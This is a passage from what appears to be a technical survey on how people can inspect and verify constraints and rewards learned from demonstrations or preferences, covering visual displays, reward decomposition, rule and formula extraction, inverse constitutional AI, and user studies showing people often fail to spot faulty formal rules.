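In colour, the first two rows would form one dark band. If the map includes the furniture, the owner can see that the band covers the rug, but without the furniture the band looks like a desk with a generous safety margin. Even with the furniture, the owner might mistake the extra width for a stopping margin of the kind that Qadri and colleagues describe. That margin depends on speed, so a floor map has to assume a particular speed, and a map for a faster robot would have a wider band.

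Each map also shows only one object and one move, so with fifty objects and five moves, the full function needs 250 maps. Averaging them would save time but obscure the rule. If the cost near the desk is 0.94 for the cup and about 0.1 for each of the other 49 objects, the average is 0.12 and the desk looks safe. Showing the highest cost instead would give 0.94, which suggests that the robot is not allowed to carry anything there and hides the mistake about the vase.

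Some recent work on inferred constraints uses maps of this kind. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* colours the learned unsafe set red and shows the paths of a simulated quadcopter and swimmer alongside it. Such a map suits an obstacle that occupies a region of space. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) infers constraints for a quadcopter with 12 state dimensions and for a robot arm with seven joints. A flat map of the quadcopter's constraint can show only two dimensions at fixed values of the other ten, and covering just five values of each of those ten would take almost ten million maps.

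Drawing the constraint on the scene avoids part of this problem. *GeoManip* (2025) expresses constraints as geometric relations between the robot's gripper and objects, and overlays coloured lines on the picture to show the gripper's directions. In one example, the robot plans to lift a banana 20 cm above a wooden box, and it adjusts the constraint after a person gives feedback. *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning* (2026) infers constraints on selected points extracted from colour-and-depth video, and describes these constraints as interpretable. A reviewer can probably check a distance between two visible points much more easily than a neural network's output. But the choice of points limits what the constraint can express, just as the choice of features does in a table. For example, a rule can't refer to the edge of the laptop unless a point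 marks it.

*Shades of Success* (2026) uses learned constraints to score how well a robot performed a task and to identify the directions in which it deviated. This checks the robot's compliance, because it takes the constraint as the standard. It could still help with validation if the owner disagreed with a score, such as a poor one for a good crossing of the rug, because the disagreement would be a reason to examine the constraint.

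Some displays for a constrained agent show what drives its choices without describing the constraint. *SafeRL-Lite* (2025) is a software library that shows which inputs most affect an agent's estimates of future reward. In its test, an agent balanced a pole on a cart under a velocity limit. The pole's angle had the highest importance score, 0.416, and the cart's velocity came third with 0.192. Nobody could work out the velocity limit from these scores.

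### Trajectories and summaries

Behaviour is often easier to judge than numbers. The simplest behavioural display in Sanneman and Shah's plan shows the best and worst trajectories according to the learned function. In the house, the best trajectory with a cup is the long way round, which looks right because the owner always went that way. If the worst trajectory is the one with the highest total penalty over a fixed number of steps, the robot spends the whole clip beside the desk, where each step is penalised slightly more than on the rug. This also looks right, so the owner approves both clips and misses the rug error.

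With more clips, somebody has to choose which situations to show. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, choose them by importance. Let Q(s,a) be the total future reward that the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less. The importance of a state is

I(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

where the maximum and minimum are over the available actions. A state matters if a wrong move there would be expensive. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, this might be a moment when a ghost is close.

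The algorithm runs the agent in simulation and keeps the most important states it finds, replacing the least important state in the summary whenever it reaches a more important one. In their tests, Amir and Amir ran 50 simulations for each summary and kept five clips of 40 states each. Each clip included the moments before and after the chosen state, since a single frame reveals little.

The clips helped people choose the better of two players, but the rule for selecting them has a serious weakness when people are looking for omissions. Suppose the robot loses 10 points for breaking a learned ban. At the fork by the kitchen, the expected scores with a cup are −12 for the desk route, −13 for the rug and −4 for the long way, so the importance is 9. If the constraint doesn't cover the vase, the scores with a vase are −2, −3 and −4, and the importance is 2. The cup clips will fill the summary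 and the vase clips will be left out, because the robot has learned no penalty that applies to the vase.

Amir and Amir recognise this problem, noting that the measure relies on the agent's own values, so a poor agent may fail to pick out states that people would consider important. Their second algorithm adds variety by comparing a new state with the most similar one already in the summary. This would help with the vase only if the measure of similarity treated a vase and a cup as very different. If similarity depended mainly on the robot's position, the algorithm would again select the cup over the vase at the same fork.

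### Breaking a decision into components

A clip shows what the robot did but not why it rejected the alternatives. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues split the reward into named components and learn a separate Q-value for each. These Q-values add up to the total Q-value. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves the same for a weighted sum, in which each component's Q-value is multiplied by its weight before being added.

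In the house, the comparison between the long way and the rug would look like this, again with a penalty of 10 for breaking a ban:

| Component | Long way | Over the rug | Advantage of the long way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | −4 | −3 | −1 |
| Desk ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rug ban | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Total | −4 | −13 | +9 |

For agents with many components, Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the table to a minimal sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages of the chosen action combined. Here the disadvantages total 1, and the rug ban alone outweighs them. An owner who reads "rug ban: +10" can see that the robot avoids the rug only because of a rule the owner never intended.

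This works only if the rug ban has its own component. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds constraints one at a time, so each could have its own row. If a neural network stores the whole constraint, the display may have only one row, "learned constraint: +10", and the owner learns very little from it.

Even when the bars look tidy, a reviewer should ask how the program learned them, because the training method affects what they show. One earlier method calculates each component's value as if the agent will next do whatever is best for that component. In a small grid world, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that an agent trained this way stood next to a treasure and kept walking into a wall. The gold component's value was based on the agent collecting gold after the wasted step, while the treasure component's value was based on it taking the treasure. The sum counted both rewards, so the wasted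 step looked better than taking the treasure and ending the game. They fix this by updating every component with the action that is best overall, and prove that a table-based version reaches the correct values.

Other researchers have added detail to the bars. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, study the bars alongside saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the agent. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) gives each component its own map, with a value for acting at every pixel, so a reviewer could see where a rug penalty applies. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) adds a prediction of when the agent will receive each component. Septon, Amitai and Amir note that the numbers don't show what would happen after an alternative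 action, and develop a visual comparison that does.

### Changing the situation

A counterfactual state is a slightly altered situation in which the agent would act differently. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) produce such states for Atari video games. In one Space Invaders example, removing a single enemy changes the agent's action from moving left and shooting to moving right.

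To make these pictures, one neural network compresses the game image while a second is trained to predict the agent's action from the compressed version. Training pushes the first network to leave out information that reveals the action. A third network then rebuilds the image from the compressed version and a set of action probabilities. Changing those probabilities produces a new image in which the agent should choose a different action.

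The owner of the household robot could ask for the smallest change that would make it cross the rug. If that change is to replace the cup with a towel, the ban depends on the cup. If it is to remove the rug and leave the cup, the ban depends on the rug and not on that part of the floor. Either answer could expose the error, but only if the owner thinks to ask about the rug. The answer also describes the policy, which may have faults of its own.

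*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) shows the learned function more directly by contrasting routes and the rewards that the function gives them. The researchers tested whether these contrasts were informative by training a computer model on them as a stand-in for a person. Training brought the model's predictions for new routes closer to the learned rewards. This suggests that the contrasts contain the right information, though people may not extract it as well as a trained model does.

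### Accepting or rejecting the explanation

These displays do not specify what happens after the reviewer finds a fault. Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, in *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment*, turn the display into a test that the learned reward must pass. Their example is a self-driving car whose training data shows drivers stopping for people walking dogs but never includes a dog without a person. The car may learn to stop only for pedestrians with dogs, when the intended rule is to stop for pedestrians or dogs.

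The agent starts with recorded routes that someone has ranked from better to worse, and calculates which reward functions fit the rankings. It explains the most probable one by giving the reward in a familiar situation and each feature's contribution to it. A tester accepts or rejects the explanation. After a rejection, the tester either supplies the correct contributions or ranks two explanations from different candidate functions. The agent discards or downgrades the candidates that conflict with this feedback and tries again, until it passes every test.

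An explanation of a familiar situation can reveal an error about an unfamiliar one. The car's explanation for a person with a dog gives little weight to "dog", so the tester can predict trouble with stray dogs. If the household robot's explanation attributes the penalty for carrying a cup past the desk entirely to "cup" and not at all to "liquid", the owner can predict that the robot will ignore the vase.

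Mahmud and colleagues also built a test much like the desk-and-rug problem. In a grid called WaterWorld, the agent should avoid water, but in training the water was always in the same places. An existing method often attached the penalty to those places instead of to water. When the water moved, that method earned an average reward of −6.33, while the agents that learned from feedback on explanations earned 2.00, the best possible score. For linear rewards, recording more routes did not replace this feedback. The existing method stopped improving after 128 routes because further ones contained nothing new about the unfamiliar cases.

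The form of the explanation made a large difference. For a linear reward, the gradient with respect to the features is the list of weights. The saliency maps in these tests used the absolute value of the gradient, so they showed that dogs mattered but not whether meeting one was good or bad. With n features, up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs fit the same map. In the dog-walking test, agents trained on feedback about saliency maps earned −15.6 on average, worse than the −4.19 earned by agents trained without explanations. Agents trained on feedback about gradients earned −2.01, almost the best possible. *REVEALE*, a workshop version of the paper, reports the same pattern, with −13.50 for saliency maps and −6.10 for no explanations.

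Mahmud and colleagues report no human testers in these experiments. They used generated feedback and averaged the results over 60 random seeds. Their method assumes that the tester's feedback is accurate. Under further assumptions, each ranking of two explanations halves the remaining candidates on average, so seven rankings would remove about 99% of them. They acknowledge that one of those assumptions, that the explanations are random, may not hold in practice. In the experiments, they used 64 rankings for linear rewards and 256 for neural networks.

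A real tester would sometimes be wrong, and wrongly accepting an explanation could do lasting damage. The algorithm treats an accepted explanation as exactly correct, so for linear rewards it assigns zero probability to every function that would produce a different explanation, including the function the owner wanted. Because people tend to approve rules whether or not they are right, the results show how well the loop can work with a reliable judge but give little indication of how well it would work with an ordinary owner.

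### Inputs without names

Most of these feature displays need inputs that people can recognise. A camera-based robot may have a network that takes thousands of pixels as input, and a weight on one pixel means nothing to the owner. The quantities inside the network are also hard to name. Sanneman and Shah accept that showing the function directly may be infeasible in such cases, and suggest showing behaviour or merged concepts instead.

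Using concepts adds another source of error, because a classifier has to determine when "holding a liquid" is true. If it wrongly labels the vase as not holding a liquid, the display may show a high penalty for carrying liquids near the desk without showing that the penalty doesn't apply to the vase.

Saliency maps don't need names because they highlight parts of the picture, but they can be misleading. Olson and colleagues cite earlier work in which some kinds of saliency map stayed the same after researchers randomised the network's parameters, so those maps can't show a reviewer much about what the network has learned. They also cite a study of game-playing agents which concluded that saliency maps alone could mislead people about an agent's behaviour.

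### A good policy can hide a bad function

Another weakness of clips is that they usually come from the policy the program trained while learning the function. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether such a policy is good evidence that the function is sound. They had a computer use a known true reward to generate preferences between pairs of recorded behaviours, and learned rewards from those preferences. They then froze the learned reward, trained a new policy on it from scratch and scored that policy by the true reward.

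In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, giving the original policy more training between rounds of data collection improved that policy but worsened new policies trained on the learned reward function. The researchers ran ten rounds of reward learning for each setting and trained five new policies on each learned reward function. They suspect that the well-trained original produced too many examples of good running, which left the reward function with little information about the clumsy movements that every new policy starts with. Someone who watched only the original policy would have preferred the reward functions that were worst for training a new one.

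A simpler test had two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. The original policies mostly stayed there, so the data contained little about the outer room. The learned reward function gave some places in the outer room falsely high rewards. Some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many earned close to nothing. Averaging five separately trained reward networks reduced the false rewards, and every new policy then did at least as well as its original.

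A map of the learned reward showed the false values in the outer room, although the original policy's behaviour did not reveal them. This is a good reason to show both the map and the behaviour when the space is small enough to map. The experiments tested rewards, not constraints, and the problem with extra training did not appear clearly in the simpler environments. Still, a learned constraint can have the same fault if its cost is too low somewhere the original policy never goes.

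The original robot always takes the long way around the study, so a clip of it looks fine. An engineer could freeze the constraint, train several new policies from different starting points and show the owner those routes as well. A robot that starts in the hall might carry a full cup straight through the study, past the cello.

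## Turning a learned constraint into rules or sentences

An owner who is shown weights, maps or clips still has to work out what the rule is. A program can try to do this for the owner and print a sentence such as "Do not carry cups past the desk or over the rug." The owner could read it in a few seconds and object to the part about the rug. Turning a learned constraint into sentences for people to read is called verbalization. Some methods instead print logical formulas, which an engineer can then put into English.

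The value of the owner's approval depends on how the robot uses the text. If its software enforces the printed rule and discards the learned function, an owner who approves the text has approved the constraint itself. If the software keeps using the learned function, the text only describes it, and the owner could approve a good sentence about liquids while the function still allows the vase past the desk.

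### Fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a display or verbalization agrees with the learned constraint it describes. The obvious measure is the share of states on which the two agree, but this can badly mislead because most constraints forbid very little. Suppose a learned function forbids 300 of 10,000 states and a sentence describing it forbids 200, with 190 in common:

| | Sentence forbids | Sentence permits | Total |
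|---|---|---|---|
| Function forbids | 190 | 110 | 300 |
| Function permits | 10 | 9,690 | 9,700 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The sentence and the function agree on 190 + 9,690 = 9,880 states, or 98.8%. But the sentence misses 110 of the 300 forbidden states, or 37%. A sentence that forbade nothing would still agree with the function on 97% of states. Intersection over union, which Zhang and colleagues used for their mazes, is a stricter measure. It ignores the 9,690 states that both allow and gives 190/310, or 61%.

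Spot checks have the same weakness. Someone who compares the sentence with the function on 50 random states has only a 45% chance of finding a disagreement. Checking ten of the 300 states that the function forbids would raise that chance to about 99%.

A sentence can have high fidelity to a learned constraint even when the constraint is wrong. "Do not carry cups over the rug" is useful to the owner because it accurately describes a mistaken constraint.

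### Rules from the places experts avoid

A rule-induction program needs examples of both permitted and forbidden states, and demonstrations supply only the permitted ones. In the 2023 workshop paper *Learning Logic Constraints from Demonstration*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens generate the forbidden ones. They train a neural network to compress each state the expert visited and then rebuild it. The network does this badly for unfamiliar states, so a large rebuilding error suggests that the expert was unlikely to go there. They also train a policy with no constraint and record the states it visits to learn which ones are attractive. If a state is attractive but has a large rebuilding error, a constraint probably kept the expert out of it.

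A second network, structured like a logical formula, then learns to separate the two kinds of state. One layer learns comparisons such as x < 10.9, the next joins them with "and", and the last joins the results with "or". After training, the researchers can read the formula from the network.

In the household, this program would also forbid both the desk and the rug. If the two are side by side, it might print one short rule, such as "holding a cup and less than three metres from the front wall". Like the "front half of the room" feature, that rule hides the fact that the rug is forbidden.

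Baert and colleagues tested the method on an agent that crosses a flat area from the bottom left to the top right, with one region off limits. They then repeated the test with some demonstrations that ignored the constraint. The last column shows the overlap with the true region, measured as intersection over union.

| Demonstrations ignoring the constraint | Learned rule for forbidden states | Overlap |
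|---|---|---|
| 0% | x < 10.9 and y > 7.6 | 0.86 |
| 10% | x < 11 and y > 6.2 | 0.81 |
| 20% | x < 10 and y > 4.4 | 0.67 |
| 30% | x < 10 and y > 13.8 | 0.40 |

Baert and colleagues conclude that the method can handle violations in up to 20% of the demonstrations. But all four rules are equally short, and a reader who didn't already know where the boundary was couldn't tell the best rule from the worst.

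The overlap measures accuracy because it compares the result with the true constraint. A fidelity test would compare the printed formula with the network. The network uses weighted combinations and returns values between 0 and 1, while the formula returns only true or false. This difference would matter if an engineer installed the network but showed the owner the formula. The researchers had not yet used the network or the formula to control an agent, and they report no outside readers.

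In *Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Deane and Ray (2025) infer weighted logical constraints so that an agent can handle conflicting social norms. Someone reviewing the constraints would have to judge each weight as well as each rule.

### Trees that serve as the cost function

A later method from the same group learns a decision tree instead of a network, so the formula matches the learned constraint exactly. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) describes each moment of expert behaviour by features such as speed and distance to the road edge. The program starts with a box that contains all the expert data. It looks for clusters of values in each feature, cuts the box along the feature that gives the cleanest split, and repeats this inside the smaller boxes. The constraint forbids everything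 outside the final boxes. A simple translation turns the tree into a formula, which is a list of forbidden combinations joined by "or".

The cost is 1 when the formula is true and 0 otherwise. The formula replaces the learned function, so there is no question of whether it describes that function faithfully. The full formula can be very long, so the researchers shorten it after training. They count how often the agent breaks each clause and delete those it hardly ever breaks. They reason that a real constraint keeps the agent from some reward, so an agent in training should break it often. In a small navigation example, deleting clauses this way leaves one of six.

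The deleted clauses may still matter. For example, the program would delete a ban on carrying cups through the study because the agent hardly ever takes that long route, but the ban would be needed if the owner moved the sofa and the robot began to go that way. The agent also trained with the full formula, so someone who reads the short one does not see the whole constraint that shaped its behaviour. Training a new agent with the short formula would make the text and the constraint match again, but the new agent would train without the deleted clauses.

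Even the shortened formulas are hard to read. For a simulated robot that avoids hazards using 16 distance sensors, the printed formula has well over a dozen clauses, many with five or more conditions. One clause forbids a sensor reading above 1.0, although readings only go up to 1. The program should have deleted a clause that the agent could never break, so the true threshold is presumably slightly below 1 and was rounded up in print. The rounding makes the clause look as if it has no effect.

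The highway experiment shows how reading a formula can reveal an error. Baert and colleagues learned constraints from recordings of cars on German motorways. They explain that one clause makes the car move left when the vehicles in the left lane are far away. They call it debatable whether this is desirable, because the car will prefer the left or middle lane. If a neural network had learned the same preference, there would have been no separate line stating it for a reader to question.

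Their explanation is also a verbalization, and it mentions only two of the clause's nine conditions. It omits, for example, the conditions that the car is in the right-hand lane and that another vehicle in the same lane is at least 219.6 away. The formula also forbids any speed below 20.67, which they describe only as a minimum speed. If the unit is metres per second, this is about 74 km/h, and a car in a traffic jam would break the rule continuously. The method forbids any value outside the range the experts showed, so the limit may mean only that nobody in the recordings drove more slowly.

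The researchers had no true constraint to compare the highway formula with, so they measured how often the car crashed or left the road. It did both less often than an agent trained with a hand-written reward. In the simulated tasks, they also applied constraints learned in one task to another. Constraints learned while a robot pushed a box were too strict for a robot that only had to reach a goal, and its reward fell from 13.9 to 0.5. Constraints learned in the goal task were too lenient for the box-pushing task, where the cost under the true rules rose from 26.2 to 54.5. No outside readers took part in these evaluations.

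### Formulas about time

Some rules depend on what happened earlier. For example, if the robot has crossed a muddy hall, the owner might want it to stay out of the kitchen until someone wipes its wheels. Temporal logic can express this rule, unlike a cost function that receives only the robot's position and next move.

Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, search for such formulas with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates by mixing and altering the better ones. The starting candidates are simple statements that something is always true, or that one thing holds until another happens. With ten state dimensions, there are 860 of these before the program adds random variations. Each candidate's score is

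(share of the agent's earlier trips that the formula rejects) × (1 if it accepts every demonstration, otherwise 0)

with a deduction for long formulas. The program then trains a new policy under the best formula, adds that policy's trips to the collection, and searches again. Mining stops when a formula accepts all the demonstrations and rejects everything else, or after four or five steps.

Because of the multiplication by zero, a single careless demonstration rules out the true constraint, as in Scobee and Sastry's method. The score favours readability only by deducting for length.

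As with the trees, the formula is itself the constraint. Cho and colleagues tested their agents in four simulated tasks, where the agents had the lowest violation scores of the methods compared and earned about as much reward as the experts. A constraint learned in simulation also worked on a real robot that inserts a peg into a shallow hole while keeping the two in contact. These results show that the formulas produce good behaviour, but not whether a person could spot a bad formula.

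Program code can also replace a learned function. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write and improve a reward function as executable code, based on expert demonstrations. Reviewers can then read the reward function that trains the agent, though most owners of household robots can't read code.

### Principles that explain preferences

Formulas need measurable features, so they are poorly suited to judging qualities like politeness. Developers usually train language models on preference data instead. To create this data, people compare two answers and record which is better, but usually not why.

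In constitutional AI, people write principles and a language model uses them to judge answers. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work backwards from the judgements to the principles:

1. A language model sees two answers and the recorded choice, and proposes principles that would explain it.
2. The program groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle at random from each group.
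4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the data, voting for one answer or marking the principle as irrelevant.
5. The program drops principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of the comparisons, and keeps the few with the largest surplus of right votes over wrong ones.

To test the constitution, the researchers gave it to a language model and counted how many of the original choices the model reproduced. Guessing would get 50%. On human preferences that the researchers had reversed, GPT-4o matched 27% of the choices without a constitution and 66% with one. On a larger sample, the figures were 34% and 61%. On the original preferences, the constitution made hardly any difference, because the model already made similar choices without it. A high score there is weak evidence of the text's quality, just as a sentence that forbids nothing can score 97%. The score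 also depends on which model is used. With the same text, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed preferences.

The constitution describes a dataset. A reward model trained on the same dataset might have learned something else, so approving the constitution does not mean approving the reward model. The constitution determines results only if someone uses it to label new data or judge new answers. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may explain the data equally well, just as several constraints fitted the owner's forty trips, and that a principle can fit the choices without having caused them.

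The method can still reveal unwanted patterns. The researchers generated 400 candidate principles from 1,000 comparisons and picked out those that looked like biases. One was to select the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity". In a large set of comparisons by users of Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing language models, it applied to 97.1% of the pairs and predicted 57.1% of those choices. Readers would question a principle worded that way, but they might have accepted it if the language model had written "gives a fuller explanation", which might have fitted many of the same choices.

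### Rules alongside a learned reward

Wang and Xiong (2025), in *AUTORULE*, use extracted rules to train a language model. DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, first explains why one answer in a pair is better. It then extracts rules from each explanation, and finally merges the duplicates, which leaves 1–2% of the original number. During training, a smaller model checks every new answer against every rule and returns 1 or 0. The total reward is

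share of rules satisfied + score from a learned reward model − penalty for drifting from the starting model

The total reward adds a score for the rules to the reward model's own score, so the rules neither replace the learned function nor describe it. In the main experiments, the researchers calculated the rule score by multiplying the share of rules satisfied by 10 and subtracting 7.5. If there were 25 rules, each would be worth 0.4 points, so an answer that broke one rule would still score higher than an answer that broke none if the reward model preferred it by more than 0.4 points. A reviewer could approve all 25 rules without learning anything about what the reward model prefers.

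The enforced rules also differ from the written ones. For every rule, the researchers instructed the checking model to return 1 only if the answer satisfied the rule and was concise. When they removed both the conciseness requirement and the scaling, the trained model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 21.6% to 14.5%, below the 16.8% of the best model trained without rules. Part of the improvement therefore depended on settings not in the list of rules.

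Wang and Xiong ran two checks on the rules. On 1,024 test pairs, they compared each rule's verdicts with the recorded preferences and found good agreement. They also had the checking model judge the same answers 100 times with some randomness. On average, it gave its more common verdict 83.6% of the time for one set of rules and 82.5% for the other (the minimum possible is 50%), so roughly one verdict in six went the other way. During training, they switched the randomness off, which makes the verdicts repeatable but not necessarily correct. Neither check compared the rules with the learned reward model, and no one outside the team reviewed the rules for mistakes. Some rules would be hard to find mistakes in anyway, such as "Balance thoroughness with brevity to prevent information overload while ensuring clarity."

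### The same principles can give different verdicts

Suppose the household robot follows three principles: prefer short routes, prefer smooth floors, and keep liquids away from the computer. The route past the desk is shorter and smoother than the long way, but it brings the cup near the computer. The robot goes past the desk if it follows the majority of the principles, and goes the long way if the computer principle has priority. The owner may have approved all three principles without realising that they allow either route.

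*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compares a language model that reads the whole constitution with a simple majority vote of its principles, using three preference datasets and six language models. With principles from the original method of Findeis and colleagues, the two agreed on only 73.4% of choices. The paper also introduces an improved method, ICAI+, which discards weak principles early and rewrites borderline ones using examples where they succeed and fail. ICAI+ raised agreement to 78.4%.

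It also brought the majority vote almost level with the language model at reproducing the original choices:

| Principles | Language model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 64.5% | 60.7% |
| ICAI+ | 65.5% | 64.6% |

This is encouraging for reviewers, because a majority vote is a complete rule that anyone can check by counting. A language model may reach its score partly by filling gaps in the constitution with its own preferences. But both approaches leave about a third of the choices unexplained.

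A decision tree would also make the combination explicit, but a majority vote that takes one line to state in English can require a tree too large to read. Clifford and colleagues prove that an exact tree for a majority vote over d principles, where d is odd, needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints, which is 16,384 for 29 principles.

Language models also differed in how they applied individual principles. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they favoured the same answer about 73% of the time. A single model asked twice gave the same answer about 81% of the time, so noise explains some of the disagreement but not all of it. A reviewer therefore needs to know which model will apply a principle to know what effect it will have.

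Other researchers have tried to get better principles. *Democratic ICAI* collects competing reasons through a debate between simulated people. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) assesses principles for qualities such as clarity and coherence. Another of its criteria, called faithfulness, concerns whether someone could twist a principle for malicious purposes and is unrelated to fidelity.

### Who has read the output

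The claim that formulas are readable is much more common than evidence for it. Siu and colleagues searched Web of Science for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with interpretability, explainability or transparency. They found 38, of which 25 claimed that people could interpret the formulas or that the formulas made a system easier to interpret. None of the 25 had tested this on anyone other than its authors. Three cited social science to support the claim, but none of the three used the cited findings in its method.

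This was a single search of one database, so it may have missed some tests. Its result still fits the work on learned constraints, where researchers usually translate their own formulas into English for the paper and evaluate them by the agent's behaviour. Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment, in which participants judged only 45% of temporal-logic rules correctly. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), on learning formulas by asking questions, lists a study with human users as future work.

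Outside readers did take part in a study of verbalized preferences, *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026). In it, a language model names ten qualities that might explain people's choices, such as humour or emotional depth in films. The program finds a direction for each quality in its numerical representation of the films, and learns a person's preferences using only those ten directions. The text therefore limits what the learned function can contain, as well as describing it. Each name still matches its direction only approximately, because the program fits the directions to a language model's ratings.

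The researchers recruited 899 people, about half for films and half for moral dilemmas. Each made 20 choices. After each choice, some of them saw what the program had inferred about their tastes and could remove any inference they disagreed with. Adding these corrections to the model improved its predictions of other choices by 4.5 percentage points for moral dilemmas. It did not improve predictions for films (−0.7 points), but film participants still clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that included their corrections. In a different version, people moved each inference along a five-step scale from "prefer to skip" to "love", which improved predictions by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films.

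The film result is a reason not to treat people's approval of a summary as evidence that it is accurate, even when it describes their own tastes. Judging a household robot's rule about cups and desks is harder for its owner, because the rule has to cover situations the owner hasn't thought of. Wojtowicz and colleagues didn't plant any errors in the summaries, so their results don't measure how often people detect errors.

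## Experiments on checking written and formal rules

A written rule helps a reviewer only if the reviewer can tell when it is wrong. In the two most direct tests of this ability, researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory gave people formal rules for an agent in a simple game and asked whether the rules would work as intended. Other experiments test related skills, such as translating formulas, inspecting technical documents and noticing what is missing from a list.

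### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues recruited 62 adults for the 2023 experiment. Some came from a volunteer pool at MIT, and others answered emails sent to research groups in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. Thirteen counted as familiar with formal methods. The researchers lowered a person's self-rating if the accompanying explanation showed a misunderstanding, such as treating everyday arithmetic as formal logic.

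Participants learned the game and the notation, answered practice questions with feedback, and then judged 30 cases drawn at random from 60. Each case showed a starting position and a rule that limited how the blue team could move. To win, a blue agent had to avoid the stationary red agents and bring the flag home. Participants could answer that the rule was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed a loss. For example, the rule "always stay two squares away from red" would, on its own, allow a loss, because an agent could stand still all game, obeying the rule but never fetching the flag.

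The rules came in three formats: the raw formula, a decision tree, and a version that replaced the symbols with English, put each condition on its own line and indented the nested parts.

On average, people judged 13.6 of the 30 rules correctly, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. That is better than random guessing, which would get about 10 right, but slightly worse than approving every rule without reading it, which would get about 15.

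The format made no significant difference to scores, although participants tended to prefer the English text and several said that it helped to see what the symbols meant. Unfamiliar symbols are therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. The length and nesting of the rules had no significant effect either, although accuracy fell slightly as rules became more complex. People more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the rank correlation was only 0.28, so familiarity accounts for about 8% of the variation in people's ranking.

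People usually judged a rule valid even when it allowed a loss, so their accuracy depended heavily on whether the rule was sound. Siu and colleagues call this tendency an affirmation bias. They suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped once they had found it. The owner of the household robot could easily do the same with "Do not carry cups past the computer desk," by imagining the robot taking a cup the long way round, seeing that the rule works, and approving it without thinking of the vase.

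People's confidence was a poor guide to which of their answers were wrong. They were more confident when they were right, but only by 0.09 standard deviations. The 13 people familiar with formal methods were very confident throughout, and their confidence did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. An owner who hired one of them to check the robot's rules would not be able to use the expert's confidence to decide which answers to recheck.

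### Asking people to draw examples

If people stop at the first winning plan, making them explore more might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* using active learning, a teaching approach in which students do something with the material instead of only reading it. They recruited 55 people for a similar game, in which a blue agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps while staying more than one square away from a red player. Each person judged ten rules as valid or invalid.

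A control group only read the rules. People in the other two groups had to draw paths on the grid before answering. They had to draw three paths that obeyed a rule and won to call it valid, or one path that obeyed it and lost to call it invalid. In one of these groups, a program rejected any path that broke the rule. After three failures in a row, people in this group could give up and guess, but the researchers counted the guess as wrong.

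Four participants thought aloud and did not count towards the scores. The researchers also excluded eight people who had plainly stopped trying, for example by spending less than a minute per question in the control group. These are the results for the rest:

| Group | People | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 13 | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing paths, no feedback | 15 | 66% | 36 minutes |
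| Drawing paths, with feedback | 15 | 67% | 40 minutes |

The overall average was 65%. All three groups did significantly better than the 50% expected by chance but did not differ significantly from one another. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent and had no clear benefit. However, the groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a useful improvement. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the first and last rows, calculated from the averages and spreads, runs from about −6 to +16 points.

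The paths people drew help explain the result. Without feedback, 34% of the submitted paths broke the rule they were supposed to illustrate. With feedback, the program rejected 108 of 506 paths. People who answered correctly were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed the rule when it was valid, but when it was invalid, people who answered incorrectly were more likely to have done so.

Accepting a rule and rejecting it require different kinds of evidence. One losing path that obeys the rule proves that the rule is faulty, but three winning paths prove very little, since the rule may allow thousands of others. A person who drew three good winning paths for a faulty rule understood much of what the rule allowed and still missed the fault. Some people who correctly rejected a rule had drawn a losing path that the rule forbade, so they got the right answer for a bad reason.

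One participant had a better strategy, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get tagged. If the rule made that impossible, the participant checked whether the robot could still fail to reach the goal in time. The household owner could likewise imagine a robot trying to soak the computer while obeying every sentence to the letter. Such a robot would look for something other than a cup, and the owner would soon think of the vase. Hurley and colleagues suggest that it may help to train people to search for such cases or to have software find them automatically, but they did not test either idea.

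### Why the two scores are not comparable

It would be easy to read the rise from 45% to 65% as progress, but much of it comes from the number of possible answers. Suppose that a participant either knows the answer or guesses at random. If k is the share of answers the person knows, the expected score with n options is

k + (1 − k)/n

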